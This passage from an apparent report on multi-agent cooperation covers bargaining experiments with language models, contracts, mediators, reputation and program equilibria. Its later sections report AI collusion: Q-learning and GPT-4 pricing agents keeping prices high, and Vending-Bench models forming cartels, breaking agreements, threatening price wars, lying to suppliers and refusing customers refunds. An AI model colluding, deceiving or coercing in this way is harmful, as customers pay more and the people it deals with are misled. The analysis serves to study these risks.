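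In the experiments, a buyer orders goods that cost the seller \$30 each to make and sells them to the public for \$60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40). The agents bargain over the quantity, which determines the total profit, and the payment, which divides that profit between them. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, with discount factors that both can see. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with three levels of capability from each company.

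| Models | Deals reached | Surplus captured | Average rounds | Surplus captured after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Theoretical equilibrium | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | 96.4% |

The strongest models found better contracts but took longer, so they lost their advantage when delay reduced the value of a deal. How much this matters depends on how the agents are used. A round between two programs takes seconds, so a discount of 10% or more per round would be realistic only if each round had some other drawback, such as needing a person to approve every offer.

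About 63% of the missing surplus (before discounting) came from agreements with poor terms, and 24% from failed negotiations. The rest came from contracts that lost money for one side, although agents were prompted to reject them. The baseline models signed such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations and the flagship models never did. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that don't reason before answering.

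The experiments above did not compare the agents with people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built programs in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth \$0.50 to everybody, but each player has a private value, between \$0.10 and \$1.00, for every other colour. On its turn, a player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two can accept or decline. Each group makes nine proposals in total.

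Qian and colleagues repeated the games that people had played, with the same starting values, but with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian agents as the players. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of values the other players might have, with a probability for each. Whenever someone accepts or declines a trade, the agent removes the values that don't fit that choice. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

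The Bayesian agents captured 74–80% of the largest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o captured 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%. GPT-4o and people had similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes at a loss, and their partners usually accepted. The models also gave up chips early that they could have used in better trades later.

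The most selfish proposals produced the highest total because Bayesian agents accept only trades that benefit them, so every completed trade raised the total. Rejections also helped, because all three agents learned something about the others' values from each one.

The Bayesian agent's strategy might not work with other partners. Qian and colleagues never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game. A Bayesian agent assumes that others will accept any trade that leaves them better off, but people may turn down a small gain if the offer seems unfair. The language models in this study date from 2024, so their generosity may not be typical of current models.

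### Who gets the larger share

In theories of alternating offers, the more patient player gets a larger share, and Liang and Xu found the same pattern with language models. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers got 40% of the surplus. When the discount factors were reversed, buyers got 71%. The equilibrium predictions were about 13% and 91%, so the shares shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an equal split than predicted.

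Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variance in the buyer's share, which is about 14% of the total variance, because the four factors they analyzed (patience, capability, the buyer's type and who proposes first) together explain only 15%. The analysis left out which company made the model, though the buyer's share varied widely by company. When models played copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

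When a model bargains against a copy of itself, the result is hard to interpret, because a large share for the buyer could mean a strong buyer or a weak seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got 91% when it bought from itself, but 61% when it bought from Gemini 3 Pro. When it sold to the other two companies' flagship models, it kept 27%. Much of the 91% therefore reflects Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller.

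An AI agent's patience is set by a number in its prompt, the discount factor. An owner who needs a quick deal can still tell the agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time, and Liang and Xu find that choosing this number well raises the owner's payoff. In their experiments, though, both agents saw both numbers and had no reason to doubt them. If owners could announce any number they liked, the other side would have little reason to believe it. If every owner chose a high number, nobody would gain an advantage and the talks might last longer. Negotiations averaged 3.4 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, compared with 2.6 when the buyer's was 0.4.

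### When both agents are willing to cooperate

Agents can fail to agree even if neither wants to exploit the other. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, using a version of Diplomacy in which all players can do well. In ordinary Diplomacy, players capture territories called supply centres and only one can win. In Welfare Diplomacy, a player earns points each year equal to its supply centres minus its military units, so players do best to disarm, as long as nobody takes advantage of them.

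Mukobi and colleagues first analyse a simplified map with at least six players, who each start with one supply centre and can take an unclaimed one next to it. In one equilibrium, all the players take their second centre and disband their units in the first winter, and if any player deviates, the rest seize its centres. In other equilibria, the players disarm later and everyone does worse. But disarming early works only if the players can rearm and punish a deviator together, so it requires more coordination than disarming later.

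On this map, everyone prefers the same plan. Mukobi and colleagues then add a player so that two neighbours have only one unclaimed centre between them. They prove in their second theorem that there are now two equilibria, one for each way of assigning the centre, and that no outcome Pareto-dominates either. Once everyone has disarmed, the neighbour who gets the centre earns 2 points a year and the other earns 1. If both keep a unit to fight for it, each earns 0, because each has one centre and one unit.

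Both neighbours want peace, and either plan would be better for both than fighting, but they can be willing to cooperate and still not know which plan to follow. When Mukobi and colleagues had language models play the full game, agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did well together by disarming, but agents designed to exploit them could do so.

Agents may also disagree about what is fair. For example, the two hot-dog vendors from earlier might choose between the beach and the airport every day. If both go to the beach, the first earns \$300 and the second \$100. The first vendor's agent has learned to aim for the highest total, so it always goes to the beach, which earns them \$600 and \$80 if the second vendor goes to the airport. The second vendor's agent has learned to follow Nash's solution without side payments, so it tries to take turns at the beach, which would earn them an average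 of \$420 and \$140 a day.

The first vendor is also at the beach on the second vendor's first turn there. Each agent may then punish the other for breaking the agreement, as with the mismatched plans in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both punish by going to the beach every day, they are back to \$300 and \$100.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues (2021) trained agents on games with several cooperative outcomes, where the players disagree about which one to choose. They used learning methods that produce cooperation in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. Agents that had learned the same standard of cooperation could cooperate, but agents that had learned different ones often failed to. Their willingness to punish, which protects them from exploitation, made these failures worse because they also punished partners who were cooperating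 by another standard.

To fix this, they trained agents that recognise more than one standard and can switch between them. This increased cooperation considerably, but a flexible agent can be pressured into a worse deal. If the first vendor's agent accepts taking turns, it earns \$420 instead of \$300. But if it would accept anything better than \$300, the second vendor can insist on the beach two days out of three, which gives the first vendor \$360 and the second \$160. An agent that refuses anything below \$420 avoids this, but it earns only \$300 whenever its partner is just as firm about a different standard.

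## Contracts, mediators, reputation and readable programs

An owner who trains an agent to be flexible or generous risks getting a worse deal than an owner who doesn't. Another way to get cooperation is to leave the agents self-interested and change the game so that cooperating is in their interest. Agents that would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma may cooperate if they can sign a contract, let a third party act for them, see each other's records or read each other's code.

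### A contract on the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator an amount $t$. Nobody pays if both make the same choice.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | $t$, $3-t$ |
| Row defects | $3-t$, $t$ | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and $3-t$ by defecting. If the other player defects, Row gets $t$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better by $t-1$ in both cases, so any $t$ above 1 makes it strictly dominant. The contract doesn't change the total payoff in any cell, and nobody pays if both cooperate. Both players have a reason to sign because each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

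Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, use the same example with $t = 1.5$ and extend the idea to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract, which can include payments on signing and payments that depend on states and actions. The contract takes effect only if everyone accepts. They prove that if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, and everyone sees the full state, every subgame perfect equilibrium has the highest possible welfare. The proposer only has to give the others what they would get without a contract and keeps the rest, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

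The same proof implies that the proposer takes the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row can propose $t = 1.5$ and a payment of 1 from Column to Row on signing. Mutual cooperation then gives Row 3 and Column 1, which is no more than Column gets without the contract. The Nash bargaining solution would give them 2 each. Christoffersen and colleagues show that letting several agents propose, which might seem fairer, removes the guarantee of efficiency, because an agent can use its own contract to improve what it gets by rejecting someone else's.

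The theorem also seems to hold only if agents don't refuse to sign merely because they expect others to refuse. When a contract requires several signatures, an agent that expects another not to sign loses nothing by refusing too.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In a prisoner's dilemma whose two-player version has the payoffs from this report's running example, agents with contracts cooperated fully at all three group sizes. Agents trained separately learned to defect, and so did agents that could reward each other without committing in advance. Without a commitment, an agent that has already benefited from its partner's cooperation gains nothing by rewarding it.

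In the river-cleaning game, an agent can pay others for each piece of waste they remove. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled with four or eight agents, because the proposer had to judge contracts before anyone had learned to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first imposed random contracts so that the agents learned to play under them, then froze that behaviour and trained only the proposing and accepting. This did at least as well as training one controller for all the agents. However, people designed the form of each contract and the agents chose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste, so the experiments don't show that agents can write a useful contract themselves.

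Contracts can also help when the efficient outcome would hurt someone. In another of the test games, an ambulance that loses 100 points per step is stuck behind cars that lose only 1. The cars would lose points by slowing down to let it merge first, but the ambulance can transfer enough points to make up for their loss and still come out well ahead.

### Promises that need no signature

The requirement that both players accept the contract matters. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000) studies players who can each make binding promises to pay the other without the other's consent. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma with higher stakes. If both players contribute, each gets 2. If neither contributes, each gets 0. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 4.

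Suppose that each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel and each gets 2. A player that stops contributing gets 4 but has to pay 2, so it gains nothing. The promises therefore support mutual contribution, but neither player wants to make that promise if the other does. Row can instead promise Column 1.1 for each contribution that either of them makes. With Column's promise of 2 still in place, the payoffs become:

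| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Row doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row now does better by not contributing, whatever Column does, and Column's best reply is to contribute. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3. If the other player promises nothing, either player can secure almost 3 by making the right promise. No outcome gives both of them 3, so no pair of definite promises leads to mutual contribution in equilibrium.

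How serious this is depends on the payoffs. In the running dilemma, Row would have to pay Column slightly more than 1 to cooperate while Row defects, which would leave Row with just under 2. Row does no better than under mutual cooperation, so one-sided promises can still support mutual cooperation. But Jackson and Wilkie also give a game whose efficient outcome is an equilibrium without promises and stops being one when players can make them. The ability to commit to payments is therefore not enough to ensure efficiency, and the rules for proposing and accepting payments matter too.

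### A mediator that acts for the players

The mediator in a correlated equilibrium only recommends actions, which doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A stronger kind of mediator acts on behalf of any player that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
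|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating weakly dominates defecting because it is never worse, and it is better when the other player also delegates. This requires no payments between the players, but it does require the mediator to defect for a player that delegates alone. If the mediator cooperated instead, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and defecting would dominate it.

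### Reputation with changing partners

A player that never meets the same partner twice can't retaliate, but later partners can punish a defector if they know what it did. Tewolde and colleagues describe one rule for doing this. Everyone starts in good standing, and a player loses its standing permanently by defecting against a partner in good standing. Players cooperate when both are in good standing and defect otherwise.

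If everyone learns of every defection, the condition for cooperation is the same as for grim trigger with a fixed partner, $\delta \ge 1/2$. Suppose instead that each later partner learns of a player's defections only with probability $r$, and cooperates if it hasn't heard. A player that always defects gets 3 in the first round and an average of $3-2r$ in later ones. Cooperating is at least as good only if $2\delta r \ge 1$. With $\delta = 0.8$, at least 62.5% of later partners must know. Baumann says more generally that reputation supports cooperation only if it is accurate and widely known.

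Partners also need to know why a player defected. If a record shows only actions, a player that defected to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself, so players may leave cheats unpunished. To tell punishment from cheating, a partner has to know who the opponent was and what standing it had, which depends on earlier matches.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other their source code. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The simplest cooperative program checks whether the two programs are identical, cooperates if they are and defects if they aren't. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching.

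According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), work from the 1980s contained this solution, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in 2004. The theory's folk theorem supports much the same payoffs as the one for repeated games, although the players play only once.

The check for identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same logic will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. In later work, each program instead tries to determine what the other will do.

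*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with them, cooperate if they find one, and defect otherwise. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that both cooperate. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and the statement would be true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate. They need not share any code, and neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.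 The 2014 programs had unlimited time to search for proofs, and the 2016 paper shows that programs with limited resources can also cooperate in this way.

A program can also simulate the other program and copy its action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a fix in which the program cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the chain is 20 programs long on average. If an opponent cooperates with probability $p$, the opponent's expected payoff is $1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, so it does best by always cooperating if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With three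 players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the number can grow without limit.

If owners choose different programs, cooperation would depend on whether those programs are compatible. The various proof-based programs do cooperate with each other. Modern agents are harder to handle because nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do. Simulation seems more practical, but each owner would have to give the other a working copy of its agent, and the other could also use that copy to find the lowest price the agent would accept. Each owner would also need assurance that the copy it receives matches the agent that actually plays.

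### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues bring repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts under one theorem. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and let $a$ be a joint action that every player prefers:

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i$$

Each of the four arrangements then has a subgame perfect equilibrium with payoffs $u(a)$. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation requires the fuller records that include earlier opponents. The proof uses the idea behind grim trigger. Everyone plays $a$, and any departure leads back to $s^*$:

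- With repetition, everyone plays $s^*$ in all later rounds.
- With reputation, players use $s^*$ in any match that involves someone in bad standing.
- A mediator plays $a$ if everyone delegates. If only some do, it plays their parts of $s^*$.
- Under the contract, each player that does its part of $a$ collects a payment from every other player, and the payment is larger than anything a player could gain by departing from $a$. If someone rejects the contract, everyone plays $s^*$.

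In the prisoner's dilemma, $a$ is mutual cooperation and $s^*$ is mutual defection. The theorem shows that self-interested agents can cooperate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements. A player gains nothing by cooperating if it expects the other to defect forever, by delegating if it expects to delegate alone, or by signing a contract if it expects the other to reject it.

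The arrangements differ in how much an agent must know about the others. Once a contract with $t$ above 1 is in force, an agent should cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do. Delegating to a well-designed mediator is also safe. With repetition and reputation, an agent's best action always depends on how others will respond, so we might expect these two arrangements to work less well in a mixed group.

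### Six language models under each arrangement

The CoopEval experiments broadly support this. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The models played the prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and didn't name the games.

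In the repetition and reputation settings, each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. In the mediator and contract settings, each model proposed a design, and all the players then voted on the proposals. The models could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are published payoffs converted to this scale.

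| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with earlier opponents' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
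| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Without any arrangement, the five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time. Contracts did best on average, mainly because of the public goods game, but repetition did best in the trust game. The margins of error for repetition and mediators overlap, so it is unclear which of the two did better.

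Reputation produced much less cooperation than the theory allows, for several reasons. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most of the models defected in the first round 50% to 100% of the time, which gave them bad records from the start. They then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. A good record didn't help either, because they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The fuller records that the theorem requires made cooperation rarer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a higher chance of further rounds also tended to reduce cooperation, although it should give players more reason to protect their reputations.

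Voting helped contracts and mediators because the group often needed only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made contributing at least weakly dominant. Most models did worse in the trust game, with success rates of 50% to 67%, though Claude reached 83%. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

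### When better-earning models spread

These averages treat all six models as equally common. If users switch to the models that earn the most, the mix will change. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses model $i$, and $f_i$ is its average payoff against the current population, each step replaces $x_i$ with

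$$\frac{x_i e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j e^{0.1 f_j}}$$

This is the multiplicative-weights rule again, applied to shares of a population instead of one player's actions. After 1,000 steps from equal shares, the average payoff on the same scale was 0.99 with repetition and 1.00 with mediators or contracts. With no arrangement, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The researchers left out reputation because its results depend on whole groups of players, and the simulation needs a table of payoffs between pairs of models.

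A simplified population shows why selection can help. Suppose a share $d$ of the players always delegate to the mediator described above, and the rest always defect. Delegators get an average payoff of $1+d$ and defectors get 1, so delegators spread. Starting from half the population, they reach 99% in about 56 steps. If they start at 1%, they rarely meet each other and make up only about 27% after 1,000 steps. Starting from equal shares of six models, most of which were already willing to cooperate, therefore favoured a good result.

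This kind of selection changes only how common each model is. The models don't learn from their losses, and nobody introduces an agent trained to exploit the survivors. Each user must also know every model's payoff and care only about that. Defectors among these six models became less common under three of the arrangements, but the results don't show that cooperation would survive a better exploiter.

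### Enforcement and mistakes

Christoffersen and colleagues assume that nobody can break a contract, because signing it changes the rewards. An experimenter can arrange this easily, but agents with separate owners need an enforcer that can observe their actions and move the money, such as a court or a platform that holds deposits. If the enforcer detects a defection with probability $q$, the expected payment is $qt$, and cooperation is dominant only when $qt$ is above 1. With $t = 1.5$, the enforcer must catch more than two thirds of defections, but with $t = 4$, a little over a quarter is enough.

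An agent loses more from a mistake when the payments are large, though. With $t = 1.5$, an agent that accidentally defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 2. One contract in CoopEval's sample prompts pays a player 18 for one action and charges it 3 for the other. If a contract like that rewarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector would get −18 and its partner 21.

Payments like these can also give very unequal results to agents that handle contracts differently. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, below the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, above the 1.5 from full cooperation. Both figures have wide margins of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. This problem mostly disappeared once selection removed the agents that occasionally defected.

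An outside body could set the payments itself, so the agents would not need to sign a contract. Baumann trained a planning agent that watches two learners and gives them extra rewards and penalties, chosen by predicting how the learners will update. The learners cooperated in every matrix game he tried, including ones where they would otherwise have defected. When he switched the planner off after 4,000 episodes, cooperation lasted in some games and broke down in others. We expect it to last in the stag hunt, where hunting stag together is already an equilibrium, but not in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

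Weaker models may also misread a contract in a game where they hardly need one. Tewolde and colleagues included a stag hunt as a check. With repetition, reputation or a mediator, all six models came close to the payoff from hunting stag together. But GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only about 3.5 out of 5 with contracts, and Qwen did no better than with no arrangement.

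## When cooperation among agents harms others

Contracts, mediators and reputations help a group of agents keep an agreement, and they work just as well when the agreement harms others. A game's payoffs cover only its players, so mutual cooperation can Pareto-dominate mutual defection and still be worse for the players' customers or the public. Collusion is cooperation in which a group of agents gains at the expense of people or agents outside it.

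### A pricing game with customers

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them \$1 per unit, and each charges either \$2 or \$3. Of 100 possible customers, 80 would pay up to \$4 and 20 would pay up to \$2.50. Everyone who buys chooses the cheaper shop, and the shops split the customers equally if their prices match. A customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

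| Prices | Shop 1's profit | Shop 2's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge \$3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Shop 1 charges \$2, shop 2 charges \$3 | 100 | 0 | 170 | 270 |
| Both charge \$2 | 50 | 50 | 170 | 270 |

For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging \$2 is defecting. By the standard used so far, \$3 is the cooperative outcome, with welfare of 160 instead of 100. But the customers lose 90 when the shops gain 60. The other 30 goes to no one, because 20 people who would have paid more than the product costs to supply now go without it.

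Everything that helps players escape a prisoner's dilemma also helps these shops keep prices high. With grim trigger, they can keep the price at \$3 if the discount factor is at least 0.4. They could also sign a contract requiring a shop that undercuts the other to pay its rival more than \$50, which would make charging \$3 the dominant action. Defection protects customers here, although it did the damage in the earlier examples.

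A third shop would make collusion harder. Each shop would earn only 53 at the high price but could still get 100 by undercutting, so the discount factor would have to be at least 0.7. Slow detection also raises the threshold. With two shops, it rises from 0.4 to 0.63 if they notice a price cut after two rounds instead of one. Pricing software tends to lower the threshold because it can check a rival's price every minute and respond at once.

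### Q-learners that punish price cuts

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on whether pricing programs learn to collude. Independent Q-learners were trained to set prices in a simulated market. The basic version had two firms, and each agent remembered only the previous period's prices. The firms sold slightly different products, so a price cut attracted only some of the rival's customers. The agents couldn't communicate, and their rewards included no explicit term for collusion.

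The researchers measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level that a single owner of both firms would earn:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after training, $\pi^N$ is the profit per firm in the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and $\pi^M$ is the profit per firm under full collusion. In the example with two shops, $\pi^N$ is 50 and $\pi^M$ is 80, so an average profit of 71 would give a $\Delta$ of 0.7. The Q-learners' average $\Delta$ was between about 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how long they explored. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

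Agents may charge high prices because they are colluding, or because they have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. To distinguish between these explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained agents to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies again. The other agent responded by cutting its price too, and prices then rose gradually to near their old level over several periods. The same pattern of punishment and return appeared when the firms had different costs or demand.

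In the two-shop example, one day of punishment is enough to deter a shop from cutting its price, because cutting earns it 100 + 50 = 150 over two days instead of 80 + 80 = 160.

This result also matters for the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements to fix prices, but firms don't generally break it by independently choosing high prices. If two Q-learners arrive at high prices without ever exchanging a message, there is no agreement between them.

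### Is this likely to happen in a real market?

One reason for doubt is that the agents needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. For a firm that changed its price once a day, 500,000 periods would take more than a thousand years, and for one that changed it every minute, about a year. Calvano and colleagues reply that firms can train their algorithms in a simulation before using them. That solves the time problem, but the simulation must include a rival that resembles the real one, and agents that learned to collude in separate simulations may not recognise each other's punishments.

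The results may also depend on how the agents explore. A learner that has stopped experimenting may keep charging \$3 only because its estimate of what \$2 earns is outdated. The retaliation after the forced price cut is evidence against this explanation, because agents that had merely missed an opportunity would have no reason to retaliate. But it does not show that the agents would still punish price cuts if they explored more, and Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners failed to cooperate when they explored too much.

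Whether pricing agents collude also depends on the algorithm they use. A shop that knows its customers' demand can calculate what \$2 would have earned without ever charging it. If it uses a no-regret rule, it will learn to charge \$2. So the evidence from Q-learning doesn't show that pricing algorithms in general will collude. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on preventing collusion among language models, summarises the Q-learning research as showing that the stability of high prices depends on timing and on what the agents can observe.

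Critics also point out that both firms used the same algorithm. Two agents that learn in the same way, at the same speed, may find it easier to move to high prices together. The tests with unequal costs and demand only partly address this objection, because the firms still learned in the same way. But firms in the same market may well buy their software from the same supplier. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study that found repricing programs were widespread on Amazon's marketplace, and infers that a substantial share of the competition there is between programs.

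### Language models that set prices

Language models weaken the objection about speed, because they don't have to learn about pricing from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each period, an agent received the recent prices, its own past profits and notes it had written earlier. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding, and the agents had no way to talk to each other. Prices rose above the competitive level in runs of only 300 periods.

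How far prices rose depended on prompt wording that most owners would consider harmless. One prompt told the agents not to take actions that would undermine profitability, and another reminded them that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher ones. Fish and colleagues also examined the agents' written plans and concluded that worry about starting a price war partly explained the high prices. An agent can therefore avoid undercutting because it expects retaliation, even if it has never experienced any.

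An owner could therefore cause collusion without intending it. This would be hard to prevent by banning certain instructions, since "maximise long-run profit" is an ordinary instruction to give an employee.

Agents can also collude without agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* tries to replicate a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. Models with persistent memory divided the market without communicating directly, with each firm specialising in some products and leaving the rest to its rival.

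Suppose the two shops in the example sell two products with identical demand. If they compete on both, each shop earns 100. If each sells a different one, it has no competition and can charge \$3. It then earns 160, the same as if the shops fixed the prices of both products. This arrangement is also easier to monitor, because each shop only has to check whether the other has started selling its product.

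Businesses at different levels of a market can also collude. According to *Institutional AI*, Affonso (2026) found that online platforms and their sellers can independently learn complementary strategies that exploit biases in customers' AI shopping agents. The customers lose money even though nobody has made an agreement.

### Agreements among vending machines

In most of these experiments, an agent could do little except choose a number. The company Andon Labs gives language models more freedom in a simulation called Vending-Bench. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model starts with \$500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money.

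In July 2026, the competitors were Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each knew the others were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could complain to simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

All three models took part in price agreements, and all three broke some. In an episode Inc. Russia describes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than \$2.15 a bottle, when the bottles cost \$1.50. Once the others had agreed, it broke the agreement by cutting its own price to \$2.14. Opus 5 sold no water overnight and matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

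Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It tried to divide the market by product type and set minimum prices, sometimes while planning to undercut the same agreement. It also began supplying its rivals, offered them discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

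| Model | Final balance in the July competition | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about \$7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about \$7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about \$3,200 | 1 |

The last column can't be used to judge which model was least trustworthy, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. The model that broke the most agreements also didn't win the competition. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that the games are more a set of observations than a firm comparison between models.

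Still, they bear on the objection about identical algorithms. These models came from three companies and didn't know which rivals they faced, yet they could propose a cartel in plain English and understand each other's terms. Talking made it easy to reach an agreement but did little to make anyone keep it, as we would expect when announcements don't directly affect payoffs and nobody enforces them.

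Collusion varied between models, even those from the same company. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an earlier post by Andon Labs, reports five games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that a plan was "technically collusion" and went ahead with it.

By September 2026, the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs ran four games between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of the three colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. The incentive to form a cartel was as strong as before, so the difference probably lies in how the companies trained the models. But all three lied to suppliers, and Opus 5.5 refused to give customers refunds.

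The models in the September games earned about \$26,600 between them, compared with \$17,600 in July. Stronger models may account for the whole increase, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the July cartels were very profitable. A price agreement that lasts one night before someone undercuts it by a cent doesn't cost customers much. Agents that are better at keeping their agreements would be a greater danger.

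### Earning money or beating the others

How much the July results apply to ordinary firms depends on what the models were trying to do. Andon Labs scores the solo version by the model's own final bank balance, and its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes winning as maximising that balance over time. The competitive version is a different game, because the mission, according to TechRepublic, is to make more money than the other models.

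Suppose that each of the two shops maximises its own profit minus the other's. The payoffs become:

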